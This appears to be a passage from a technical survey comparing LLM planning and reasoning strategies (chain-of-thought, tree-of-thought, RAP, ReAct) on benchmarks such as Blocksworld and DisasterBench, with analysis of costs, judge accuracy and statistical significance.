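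Parashar and colleagues found that tree-of-thought helped the 405B model on short problems, but the advantage disappeared beyond about four steps, and tree-of-thought eventually did worse than chain-of-thought. They suggest that the model is biased toward certain steps and that these biases add up over a long plan.

On the Game of 24, by contrast, tree-of-thought raised the 405B model's score from 7% to 69%. The search is only a few steps deep, and each line of arithmetic ends with the numbers that remain, so the judge is given the current state. If 4 and 6 are left, for example, it is easy to tell that 24 is within reach. Judging a partial Blocksworld plan often requires working out where the blocks are first.

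The benchmark also compares costs. Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the number of tokens it generated for each task:

| Method | Blocksworld | Game of 24 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 3.5%, 32,000 | 6.0%, 8,000 | 79.8%, 19,000 |
| Self-consistency | 4.5%, 170,000 | 6.0%, 40,000 | 86.7%, 240,000 |
| Tree-of-thought | 13.9%, 1.1 million | 1.0%, 36 million | 60.0%, 4.4 million |
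| RAP | 46.8%, 490,000 | 1.0%, 15 million | 87.3%, 9.9 million |

On Blocksworld, RAP used about 15 times as many tokens as chain-of-thought and solved about 13 times as many problems, so it used nearly the same number of tokens per solved problem. Tree-of-thought used 34 times as many tokens as chain-of-thought and solved 4 times as many problems. On GSM8K, RAP beat self-consistency by only 0.6 points with about 41 times as many tokens. On the Game of 24, both search methods used millions of tokens and did worse than chain-of-thought, because the 8B model was too weak to generate and evaluate the steps.

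Counting only generated tokens also understates how much computation search uses, because a model has to process the prompt and the action to calculate the action's likelihood, even though it generates nothing. The cost of search is easier to see with a commercial model. Parashar and colleagues estimate that running tree-of-thought with GPT-4o on 100 Game of 24 problems costs about $60.

The paper also tested o1, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. With direct prompting and no examples, o1 solved 99.2% of the Blocksworld problems, and the smaller o1-mini solved 48.3%. On other tasks o1 did worse, solving 58.3% of the trip-planning problems and 0.6% of the problems on a small Rubik's Cube. The paper reports that o1 can cost up to 60 times as much as a standard model.

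### How accurate does the judge have to be?

Every search method relies on a judge to decide which partial plans to keep. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how good the judge has to be for tree search to be worthwhile. They compared tree search with re-ranking, in which a model writes several complete answers and the judge picks the highest-scoring one.

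The tasks were turning questions into database queries and writing short Python programs for math problems. In the tree search, each step was a clause of the query or a line of code. CodeLlama-13B, an open model for writing code, generated the candidate steps.

To control the judge's accuracy, the researchers built an artificial judge with access to the right answers. It gave the correct score s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. Tree search consistently did worse than re-ranking when τ was 0.8 or lower. At 0.9, tree search improved sharply and began to do better than re-ranking.

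A calculation shows why a bigger search can need a better judge. Suppose a small search produces 5 complete plans and has a 40% chance of including a valid one, while a large search produces 50 and has a 90% chance. In either case, at most one plan is valid. The judge approves or rejects each plan, and the program picks at random from the approved plans, or from all the plans if the judge approves none.

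With a 90% accurate judge, about 5 of the 49 invalid plans in the large search get approved by mistake. Even if the judge also approves the valid plan, the program picks it only about 20% of the time. The overall chances of ending up with a valid plan are:

| Judge's accuracy | Small search | Large search |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22% | 7% |
| 90% | 30% | 16% |
| 95% | 35% | 32% |
| 99% | 39% | 70% |
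| 100% | 40% | 90% |

The large search is far more likely to find a valid plan, but it is also more likely to choose an invalid one unless the judge is very accurate. The break-even accuracy here is between 95% and 99%, but it depends on the assumptions, so the 90% that Chen, White and colleagues found isn't a universal threshold. Real judges also give graded scores, and their mistakes aren't independent. In a tree, the judge also makes decisions at every level, so it can discard the right branch long before any plan is complete.

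Most of the real judges in the study were not accurate enough. The researchers gave each judge pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect, and counted how often it scored the correct one higher. GPT-4 Turbo did so for 76% of the pairs on both sets of database questions and 94% on the math problems. CodeLlama-13B, judging the same kinds of programs it wrote, did so for 49% to 62% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

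Running the programs helped much more than changing the search. On Bird, the harder set of database questions, CodeLlama-13B often chose programs that didn't run when it acted as the judge. When the researchers automatically rejected those programs and gave it the output of the others, its accuracy rose from 49% to 80%. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 89% with the same help.

But tree search wasn't worthwhile even with these improved judges. With the best of them, re-ranking answered 70.3% of the questions correctly on Spider, the easier set, and tree search answered 67.5%. On Bird, the figures were 23.7% and 21.7%. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower in the simulations. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the improved judge, a Bird question took about 18 seconds with re-ranking and more than four minutes with tree search.

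Chen, White and colleagues then looked at the questions that re-ranking got right and tree search got wrong. In at least half of them, the judge scored a wrong program higher than a correct one. In the rest, tree search stopped before it found a correct program. Searching longer might fix these cases, but it would also give the judge more wrong programs to score.

With a perfect judge, tree search beat re-ranking on Spider, by 76.2% to 71.0%. Its leads on Bird and on the math problems weren't statistically significant. These tasks are short, and writing a query differs from arranging actions with preconditions, so the effects may differ in size for planning. The problem with weak judges should still apply, because the calculation doesn't depend on the kind of plan being judged.

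### Should the model write the search program instead?

In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) argue that methods such as RAP are wasteful because they call a language model throughout the search, and that they also give up the soundness and completeness of classical planners. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it always finds a plan when one exists. RAP can lose both properties when the model predicts states incorrectly, as in the previous section's examples.

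Katz and colleagues instead have the model write code for the two parts of the search that depend on the problem. One function lists the states that can follow from a given state, and another checks whether a state satisfies the goal. An ordinary search algorithm does the rest. For the three-block problem, the code could be as short as this (an invented example, with each stack listed from bottom to top):

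```python
def successors(stacks):        # start: [["A", "C"], ["B"]]
    for i, source in enumerate(stacks):
        block, rest = source[-1], source[:-1]
        others = stacks[:i] + stacks[i+1:]
        if rest:                             # move to the table
            yield others + [rest, [block]]
        for j, target in enumerate(others):  # move onto a stack
            new = others[:j] + [target + [block]] + others[j+1:]
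            yield new + ([rest] if rest else [])

def is_goal(stacks):
    return ["C", "B", "A"] in stacks
```

From the starting state, the first function produces the same three moves as the tree in the previous section: C to the table, C onto B, and B onto C. Once the code exists, the program can examine thousands of states without calling the model again. Five blocks, the most in RAP's first test, have only 501 possible arrangements on a table, so a computer can try them all almost instantly.

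With this approach, Katz and colleagues solved every problem in four datasets with only a few model calls. This is strong evidence that calling a language model during the search is unnecessary when a program can represent the rules. A person still had to help correct the code. In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues (2025) replaced that person with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. They again reached 100% accuracy in every domain they tried.

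The tests matter because a model's code can be wrong, as it was when Qwen3.5-27B wrote programs to list reachable states. The approach also requires rules that can be written in code, which excludes tasks such as judging whether a passage is coherent.

External checks can restore some of the guarantees when the model stays in the search. Sharon describes validators that test whether a partial plan is executable, and a program can use them to reject illegal steps before they enter the tree. A final check by VAL would make the method sound, because the program would then return either a valid plan or nothing. *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to guide a classical planner through large problems. It never executes the model's suggestions directly, so every plan it returns is valid.

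Completeness is harder to restore, because a checker cannot approve a plan that the model never proposed or that the search discarded. In practice, losing completeness may be less serious than losing soundness. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), which tests planning programs written by language models, found that soundness was important for performance but completeness was not always necessary.

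### Search on a fixed budget

To decide whether search is worthwhile, one has to compare methods at the same cost, but cost is hard to define. A token from a large judge costs more than a token from a small model that proposes steps. Wei and colleagues suggest estimating the computation for each problem as

C ≈ 2 · P₁ · T₁ + 2 · P₂ · T₂ + V

where P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of parameters in the model that proposes steps and the model that judges them, T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tokens they process, and V is the cost of any external check. Suppose that an 8-billion-parameter model writes 1,000 tokens and a 70-billion-parameter judge processes 500. The judge handles only a third of the tokens but accounts for about 81% of the computation.

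One way to save money is to drop the judge. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) instead uses the probabilities the model assigned to its steps when it wrote them, which requires no further calls. The method, Levin tree search, always extends the partial plan with the lowest g / π, where g is the number of steps so far and π is the probability of the whole path.

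Suppose the model gives one first step a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3. The search starts with the more likely step, which has a cost of 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7. If the best continuation has a probability of only 0.1, the cost of that path rises to 2 / 0.06 ≈ 33. The other first step has a cost of 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3, so the search switches to it. A depth-first search would explore everything below the more likely step before trying the other.

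Pendurkar and Sharon compared this with depth-first tree-of-thought on the same budget of model queries. Each step counted twice for tree-of-thought, once for writing it and once for judging it. These are their Blocksworld results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Length of plan | Levin tree search | Depth-first tree-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| 4 steps | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| 6 steps | 17.8% | 9.2% |
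| 8 steps | 10.6% | 4.6% |

Levin tree search kept its lead when the budget was larger, because depth-first search could still get stuck in the wrong part of the tree. Its gains therefore don't come only from saving half of the queries. But both methods score low. The model's probabilities take little compute to obtain but may not be a good guide, and search can't do much if the model rarely proposes the right steps.

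A larger token budget doesn't always help, because a search algorithm that works well with a small budget may waste a large one. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) reports that a standard tree search, based on the one in the game-playing program AlphaZero, stopped improving on GSM8K as its budget grew and then became less accurate. A modified version, which used a different rule to divide the budget among the branches, kept improving.

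*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) shows how the waste can happen by comparing three methods on difficult math problems, each with a budget of 20,000 tokens. Repeated sampling produced many complete answers but never reused a good beginning. One tree search was still opening new branches near the root when it had few tokens left to finish them. The other tree search went deep early, which saved tokens but risked settling on a bad approach too soon.

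Search should also be compared with less structured ways of using the same tokens. Bohnet and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized open Google model, plan trips and schedule meetings using tree-of-thought, Monte Carlo tree search and a debate between copies of the model. With few examples in the prompt, these methods made Gemma competitive with much larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo. The debate did about as well as Monte Carlo tree search, although it used no tree. The researchers suggest that, for tasks like these, considering several solutions may matter more than how the model searches through them.

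## What happens when all five are run on the same tasks?

Most experiments so far compared two or three strategies, each with its own models and tasks. The exception is DisasterBench, the set of disaster-response workflows from the first section, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026. They ran all five strategies on the same 233 tasks with 14 models. ReAct had the highest average score and reasoning-via-planning (RAP) the lowest. But ReAct's lead comes from three small models of one family, and the five prompts differ in more than strategy. For most models, the gap between the best and second-best strategies is small enough to be due to chance.

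### Building the tasks

To create the tasks, experts recorded which of the 26 tools can use each tool's output for four kinds of work: comparing satellite images from before and after a disaster, reconstructing poor images, detecting objects and crowds in bad weather, and predicting rain and floods. Chen and colleagues sampled workflows from the resulting network of tools. For each workflow, GPT-4o wrote a request in the style of a disaster manager, naming the input files but not the tools. Experts reviewed every request twice and revised or dropped the ambiguous ones.

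The models see a description of every tool, with its inputs and outputs, but not the network. Many of the tools sound alike. For example, there are separate tools for detecting objects in fog and in low light, and for finding anomalies in forests and in cities. A simple program that matched the words of the request to the tool descriptions found the right sequence of tools in only 5.6% of tasks.

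The workflows are short, averaging 2.53 steps, and 35 of them have a single step. Unlike in the blocks problem, working on one part of the goal doesn't get in the way of another. The hard part is telling similar tools apart and connecting them correctly.

### The scores

Chen and colleagues queried the models in March and April 2026. These are the shares of plans that matched the reference exactly. The last row leaves out the three Ministral models, small models from the French company Mistral:

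| Model | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Tree-of-thought | RAP | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 68.2% | 72.5% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.1% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 65.7% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.9% | 36.1% | 50.2% | 34.3% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.1% | 62.7% | 53.2% | 35.2% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 55.8% | 62.7% | 64.0% | 63.1% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 57.5% | 66.5% | 62.2% | 61.4% | 61.4% |
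| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.4% | 62.2% | 59.2% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.5% | 63.1% | 58.4% | 50.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.6% | 58.8% | 41.6% | 28.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.9% | 61.4% | 59.2% | 42.9% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 26.2% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 26.6% |
| Ministral-14B | 20.2% | 33.5% | 16.3% | 18.9% | 50.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 21.0% | 12.9% | 44.2% |
| Ministral-3B | 10.3% | 21.0% | 18.9% | 3.9% | 36.9% |
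| Average | 44.9% | 51.4% | 46.9% | 41.2% | 54.3% |
| Average without Ministral | 52.1% | 57.7% | 54.5% | 49.2% | 57.1% |

The choice of model matters much more than the choice of strategy. Averaged over the five strategies, Gemini scored 71% and Ministral-3B 18%, a gap of 53 points. The best and worst strategies were only 13 points apart.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that the best strategy depends on how strong the model is. Among what they call frontier models, Gemini did best with tree-of-thought and GPT-5.4 with RAP. Four of the seven models in their "strong open-source" group, which runs from DeepSeek-V3.2 to Llama-3.3-70B in the table, did best with chain-of-thought. Four of the five smaller models did best with ReAct. Their explanation is that search works only if the model can judge unfinished plans, which weak models do badly, so they do better when they reason about one step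 at a time.

This fits the previous section, where search with an inaccurate judge did worse than picking from a few complete answers. But the table has exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models, did best with RAP, while the two much stronger DeepSeek models scored about 19 and 24 points lower with RAP than with direct prompting.

### Right tools, wrong plan

A plan can name the right tools in the right order and still fail because a tool gets the wrong file. Chen and colleagues measure this with the semantic-execution gap, which is tool accuracy (the share of plans with exactly the right sequence of tools) minus exact match. The gap averages 8.2 points for direct prompting, 6.7 for chain-of-thought, 9.0 for tree-of-thought, 7.9 for RAP and 6.8 for ReAct.

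Llama-3.3-70B with direct prompting has the largest gap between choosing the right tools and getting the whole plan right. It chose the right tools in 142 tasks but wrote only 90 fully correct plans. With chain-of-thought, it chose the right tools in 156 tasks and wrote 137 fully correct plans. So most of its improvement came from naming files and outputs correctly, not from choosing better tools.

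Exact match understates how well GPT-5.4 chooses tools with RAP. The model chose the right tools in 180 tasks with RAP and 165 with ReAct, but RAP leads by only three tasks on exact match because the model made more parameter mistakes with RAP. If a program could fill in the file references automatically, RAP might be the better choice for this model.

Still, choosing tools is the larger problem. Depending on the strategy, 84% to 89% of the plans with the right tools were also right in every other respect.

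### Finding the first mistake

A mistake early in a plan often causes others. If the model picks the wrong tool at step 1, step 2 will refer to the wrong output too. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote a program that finds the first point of failure. At each step, it compares the model's plan with the reference plan, checking the tool, then the inputs and outputs, then the dependencies, and it stops at the first difference. If all the overlapping steps match, it checks whether the model's plan is too long or too short.

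The flood workflow from the first section, which predicts rainfall, converts the data and predicts flood depth, can fail in each of these ways:

- If the model leaves out the conversion and goes straight to flood depth, the program records a wrong tool at step 1.
- If the model includes all three tools but sends unconverted data to the last, it records a parameter error at step 2.
- If the plan ends after the conversion, it records an early stop.
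- If the plan goes on to predict traffic speeds, which nobody asked for, it records an extra step.

These are the first mistakes for each strategy, as shares of its failed plans:

| Strategy | Failed plans | Wrong tool | Wrong parameter or dependency | Extra steps | Early stop | Unreadable format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1,797 | 50.4% | 34.6% | 13.0% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Chain-of-thought | 1,584 | 54.6% | 31.7% | 11.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
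| Tree-of-thought | 1,733 | 52.3% | 31.0% | 15.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| RAP | 1,918 | 32.2% | 50.1% | 6.6% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| ReAct | 1,491 | 58.2% | 28.7% | 11.3% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Almost no plans are unreadable, so the models can write JSON. Pure dependency errors are also rare, at no more than 1.8% of any strategy's failures, partly because the program checks inputs before dependencies. A reference to the wrong step also appears in the inputs, so it usually counts as a parameter error.

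RAP fails differently from the other strategies. Its first mistake was a wrong tool in about 620 plans, compared with about 900 for direct prompting. But it made about 960 parameter errors, compared with about 620 for direct prompting. It also stopped early in 11.1% of its failures, while no other strategy exceeded 2%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that weak models can't judge partial workflows reliably, so the search ends before the plan is complete. The counts for individual models don't fit this explanation well. Of RAP's roughly 213 early stops, 70 came from DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the stronger models. Early stopping was not among the three most common mistakes for the Ministral models, which did worst with RAP. Ministral-8B got parameters wrong in 140 of its 203 failures. Without DeepSeek-V3.2, early stops make up about 8% of RAP's failures, so RAP does tend to stop early, but less than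 the average suggests.

The RAP prompt may be partly responsible. It has the model break the task into smaller questions and answer each with a partial plan. The model ends this process by writing "Now we can answer the question" and then puts the final plan together. If it writes this too soon, the plan will be short. Copying file references from several partial plans into a final one also gives the model more chances to get them wrong, though nobody has tested either explanation.

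### Longer plans

Accuracy falls sharply with every strategy as the number of steps increases. Even Gemini, which was nearly perfect on single-step tasks, got only about 53% to 61% of the four-step tasks right, depending on the strategy. The strategies also perform more alike on longer plans.

This is a steeper fall than the simple formula from the first section predicts. If Gemini got each step right 95% of the time, it would get 81% of the four-step plans right. Later steps must be harder than single-step tasks, which makes sense because a single-step task has no references to earlier outputs. Exact-match scoring probably adds to the fall, because it counts workable alternatives as wrong and longer plans have more of them.

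### Unequal prompts and budgets

The comparison also varies several things besides the strategy:

| Strategy | Solved examples in the prompt | Temperature | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree-of-thought | 2 | 0.5 | about 24 |
| RAP | 3 | 0.5 | about 50 to 200 |
| ReAct | 4 | 0 | about 2.5 |

(Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words. At 0, it always takes the most likely one.)

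Chain-of-thought beat direct prompting for 12 of the 14 models, which is unlikely to be luck. The most serious problem with crediting the reasoning is that the chain-of-thought prompt also includes two example plans that the direct prompt lacks. These show a model exactly how to refer to an earlier step's output, and several models improved at this. Parameter errors as the first mistake fell from 72 to 31 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 87 to 29 for Llama-3.1-8B. Measuring how much the reasoning contributed would require giving direct prompting the same two examples with the reasoning removed.

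The number of examples can't explain all the differences between methods, though. Llama-3.3-70B solved 137 tasks with chain-of-thought, which has two examples, but only 97 with tree-of-thought, which also has two, and 90 with ReAct, which has four.

ReAct's examples also show more kinds of workflow, including the flood workflow itself. The conversion tool appears in seven of the 233 tasks, so for those tasks the prompt contains much of the answer. ReAct leads chain-of-thought by an average of about 6.6 tasks per model. A single well-chosen example could produce a lead that small, though this doesn't show that the flood example did. Verma and colleagues found that ReAct's success in ALFWorld depended heavily on how closely the examples resembled the task.

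In DisasterBench, the model also writes ReAct's observations itself. This version of ReAct is effectively chain-of-thought with a fixed layout and two more examples, so its score doesn't measure the value of real feedback. Chen and colleagues count about one call per step, although the prompt is written to get the whole trace and the final plan in one response.

The tree-of-thought search was fairly weak. At each level, the model writes seven candidates and votes five times on which is best, and the program keeps only one. The search always ends after two levels, close to the average length of a workflow. This limit doesn't seem to have cut plans short, because tree-of-thought had the fewest early stops of all, but it gives the search little chance to correct a bad start.

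By default, RAP runs five rounds of search, with 16 candidate questions at each expansion and 32 samples to measure self-consistency. Chen and colleagues reduced these numbers for expensive models such as Gemini to save money, so a difference in RAP scores between two models may partly reflect a difference in the amount of search.

The strategies also use very different amounts of computation. On Gemini, tree-of-thought solved two more tasks than chain-of-thought but needed about 5,400 more calls. Chen and colleagues didn't record tokens, so the computation can't be compared exactly. In *LLM Reasoners*, Hao and colleagues at least limited both search methods, tree-of-thought and RAP, to ten reasoning chains each.

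### Which differences are larger than chance?

A score on 233 tasks is an estimate of how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score p on n tasks as

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 60% on 233 tasks has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 66%. Most of the stronger models' scores lie in that range.

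Comparing two strategies task by task is more precise than comparing these intervals, because both strategies tend to succeed on the easy tasks and fail on the hard ones. Only tasks that one strategy solves and the other fails help show which is better. Gemini solved 171 tasks with tree-of-thought and 169 with chain-of-thought. In the best case for tree-of-thought, it solved all 169 of those tasks plus two more. If the strategies were equally good, both of those extra tasks would still favor the same strategy half the time, just as two coin flips match half the time.

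GPT-5.4 solved 153 tasks with RAP and 150 with ReAct. Even if RAP solved every task that ReAct did, plus three more, chance would produce such a one-sided result 25% of the time. A lead would have to be at least six tasks, or 2.6 percentage points, before it could pass the usual 5% threshold. The claim that frontier models do best with search therefore rests on two leads, both too small to count as evidence.

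Most leads need to be larger than six tasks, because each strategy will solve some tasks that the other fails. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference between two models is usually about as large as that of one model's score. By this rule of thumb, a lead on DisasterBench has to be about 6 points, or 15 tasks. Two prompts for the same model may agree more often than two different models do, in which case a smaller lead would be enough.

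Only five of the 14 models have a best strategy that leads the runner-up by that much. They are DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, which did best with chain-of-thought, and the three Ministral models, which did best with ReAct. DeepSeek-R1 only just qualifies, with a lead of 15 tasks.

Chen and colleagues ran each strategy once. They argue that the differences, often above 5 points, are large enough that a repeat run would still show them. They also note that direct prompting, chain-of-thought and ReAct give the same output every time at temperature 0. However, Wang distinguishes noise in the model's answers from noise in the choice of questions, and a deterministic model removes only the former. Miller adds that lowering the temperature may not even reduce the total noise, because it can turn small differences in ability into all-or-nothing results. For example, a model that would solve a task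 60% of the time at a normal temperature may solve it every time at 0, while one that would solve it 40% of the time may never solve it.

The overall ranking of ReAct and chain-of-thought is also uncertain. Each did better with seven of the 14 models. Without the Ministral models, chain-of-thought averages 57.7% and ReAct 57.1%. Chain-of-thought's lead would be larger without DeepSeek-V3.2, whose chain-of-thought score fell to 36.1% mostly because of a formatting problem, which the next section explains.

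ReAct's gain on the Ministral models is unlikely to be due to chance. Ministral-14B solved 118 tasks with ReAct and 78 with chain-of-thought. Even if the two strategies never solved the same task, which is the worst case for ReAct, those 196 tasks would split this unevenly by chance only about 0.5% of the time. The worst-case figures for Ministral-8B and Ministral-3B are about 3% and 0.2%.

ReAct's gain over chain-of-thought is harder to interpret because it has a different source in each model. Ministral-14B wrote 59 plans with chain-of-thought that contained the whole reference plan followed by extra steps, but only 16 with ReAct. These longer plans waste time, but many would presumably give the user everything they asked for. If they counted as successes, Ministral-14B would have 137 with chain-of-thought and 134 with ReAct, eliminating ReAct's advantage. ReAct's lead would shrink from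 30 tasks to 8 for Ministral-8B. For Ministral-3B, it would grow from 37 to 42, because ReAct mainly helped that model choose the right tools.

Four small models, Qwen3.5-9B and the three Ministral models, each solved between 34 and 43 fewer tasks with RAP than with chain-of-thought, and these differences also pass the worst-case test. But Llama-3.1-8B solved five more tasks with RAP, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B had even larger losses, of 64 and 70 tasks. This version of RAP is more accurately described as unreliable on most models below the frontier than as failing in proportion to a model's weakness.

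Stronger models have come out since April 2026, so the best score of 73.4% is probably out of date. It is unknown whether the small differences between strategies on Gemini would shrink further on its successors.

### The same strategies with a plan checker

The closest other study, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026), leaves out RAP but avoids two of DisasterBench's weaknesses. It gives no solved examples to any strategy, and it checks plans with VAL, so every valid plan counts as correct. Its 50 tasks come from five domains: Blocksworld, a robot that carries balls, package delivery, assigning traffic to servers, and placing hospital patients in beds. Ten of the tasks have no solution.

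Direct prompting, chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought produced whole plans. ReAct worked in a simulator, where it could look at the current state or change it. These are the shares of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved:

| Model | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Tree-of-thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
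| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 22.5% | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 62.5% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Tokens per task | 1,500 | 4,300 | 32,300 | 25,600 |

Chain-of-thought raised the scores of three of the four models by 15 to 20 points. Since neither prompt had examples, this is better evidence than DisasterBench that the reasoning itself helps, but it is not conclusive. With GPT-4o, chain-of-thought solved nine tasks that direct prompting missed and missed one that direct prompting solved. That difference would be significant if it were the only comparison, but the researchers made 20, and none of the differences remained significant after they corrected for this. With so few tasks, a difference had to reach about 25 points to remain significant.

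Tree-of-thought used about 22 times as many tokens as direct prompting and did worse for three of the four models. Parashar and colleagues saw a similar decline on longer problems. Their version kept the two best partial plans at each of six levels, so the poor result isn't specific to DisasterBench's very narrow search.

The researchers chose these older models, which were not trained in long reasoning, because the strategies date from the same period. As in DisasterBench, the model mattered more than the strategy. Average success on whole plans ranged from 17% to 61% across models and from 28% to 48% across the six prompting strategies.

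All the strategies were bad at noticing that a task had no solution. In one such task, the only truck in the destination city was missing. Across all the experiments, models recognized an impossible task in 32 of 360 attempts. ReAct with GPT-4o did relatively well, recognizing four out of ten.

### Why ReAct finished last

ReAct did worse than direct prompting with all four models. This is striking because an agent in this simulator can copy a whole-plan strategy by reading the task, writing a complete plan, and then carrying it out one action at a time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that such an agent would do at least as well as the strategy it copies.

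With ReAct, the agents checked the current state before only 6.4% of their actions, although the prompt advised them to do so when unsure. This explains why they gained nothing from the simulator, but not why they did worse than strategies that can't check the state. The researchers suspect that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan.

The simulator's rules also matter. This one ended an attempt as soon as the agent tried an illegal action, and it only acknowledged legal ones. GPT-4o did much worse here with ReAct than when it reasoned through a whole plan, whereas it did much better with ReAct in Stein and colleagues' more forgiving simulator. The two studies also used different problems, but a reversal this large suggests that ReAct's advantage depends on being able to make mistakes safely. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator that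 reported illegal actions without ending the attempt would favor the agents.

However, explanations don't always help. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 on 100 problems from each of five domains. They compared ReAct using observations the model wrote itself with ReAct using a program that checked each proposed action. The checker raised success from 45% to 51% in Blocksworld and from 41% to 45% in a small grid with two rooms. In a maze, success was 5% with or without the checker.

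They also found that the ranking of strategies changed with the domain. Tree-of-thought solved 40% of the Blocksworld problems and self-consistency solved 31%, but on the grid tree-of-thought solved 12% and self-consistency solved 45%. Their tree-of-thought was only a prompt, with no program to store the branches, so it tests whether a model can imitate a search in its own text rather than whether search itself works.

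### When one strategy gets the other's leftovers

Another comparison on tool workflows shows how much an experiment's design can affect its result. In *SPIRAL*, Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested chain-of-thought, ReAct, tree-of-thought and several forms of Monte Carlo tree search on two sets of tasks, one using everyday services as tools and the other using AI models. They repeated every test with five random seeds, which few of the other studies did.

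ReAct and tree-of-thought were run only on the tasks that chain-of-thought had failed. Each one's score counted the tasks that either it or chain-of-thought solved, so neither score could be lower than chain-of-thought's. Suppose chain-of-thought solves 60 of 100 tasks and ReAct alone would solve 50, including 5 that chain-of-thought missed. ReAct would score 65% under this method, even though it is the worse strategy.

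ReAct and tree-of-thought improved the results only slightly, even though they were given a second chance at the tasks that chain-of-thought had failed. On the everyday services, Llama 4 Maverick solved 58.0% of the tasks with one chain of thought. Retrying the failures raised this to 61.6% with ReAct and 61.0% with tree-of-thought. Giving tree-of-thought a larger tree made no difference. Self-consistency with three chains of thought reached 60.6% without a second chance.

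## Why can a reasoning trace spoil a structured plan?

Chain-of-thought usually beat direct prompting on the disaster workflows, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did much worse with it. The model solved 135 of the 233 tasks (57.9%) with direct prompting but only 84 (36.1%) with chain-of-thought. Chen and colleagues then reran chain-of-thought in JSON mode, an API setting that forces a model to output valid JSON, and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 145 (62.2%).

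They call the problem "instruction clash". The chain-of-thought prompt asks for free-form reasoning followed by a plan in strict JSON, all in one response. They think these two aims compete, and that some models prioritize the reasoning and fill in the plan badly. Their main evidence is that the first mistake in a failed plan was a parameter error in 114 tasks (49% of the total) with chain-of-thought, compared with 32 tasks with direct prompting. They take the recovery in JSON mode as confirmation that the reasoning was sound and only the formatting failed.

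A drop of 51 tasks is too large to be due to chance, but it happened in only one model. Across the other 13 models, cases where the first mistake was a parameter error fell from 588 with direct prompting to 385 with chain-of-thought, though the two solved examples in the chain-of-thought prompt may explain part of that decrease.

### A possible numbering mistake

Mixing up files after choosing the right tools cannot alone explain DeepSeek-V3.2's failures, because its tool accuracy also fell, from 159 tasks to 96. Of those 96 plans, 84 were fully correct, so only 12, about 5% of all plans, had the right tools and some other error. At least 102 of the 114 plans that first failed on a parameter therefore also failed on tool accuracy.

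The scoring rules suggest a reason. The prompt tells the model to number the steps from 0, but a person reasoning in words would normally start with "Step 1". If the model carried that habit into the JSON, the flood workflow would begin like this (an invented example, with some fields left out):

```json
[
  {"step": 1,
   "agent": "Precipitation_Nowcasting",
   "inputs": {"radar": "storm_radar.npy"}},
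  {"step": 2,
   "agent": "precipitation_data_convert_tool",
   "inputs": {"rain": "<GENERATED>-1-PredictedPrecipitation"}}
]
```

The plan uses the right tools, and its second step refers to the correct earlier step. But the program that looks for the first mistake compares step numbers before anything else, and it records a wrong number as a parameter error. Tool accuracy also requires the right step numbers, so the plan fails on that measure too. A few lines of code could repair the plan by subtracting 1 from every step number and reference.

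Misnumbering would also help explain why the number of tasks where the first mistake was a wrong tool fell from 55 to 30, because the program stops at the bad number and never checks the tool.

A plan could also fail both tests if it used a wrong file early and then chose a wrong tool or had the wrong length. With direct prompting, this could explain at most about a quarter of the parameter errors, assuming the model numbered its steps correctly. With chain-of-thought, it would have to explain about 90% of them, which seems unlikely for a model that usually chose the right tools under other conditions.

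This is still an inference. The prompt states the numbering rule, and tree-of-thought, which gave the model similar instructions and examples, produced only 24 parameter errors. Counting the saved chain-of-thought plans that start at step 1 would settle the question. If most do, the reasoning trace spoiled the output, but the underlying plans may have been about as good as before.

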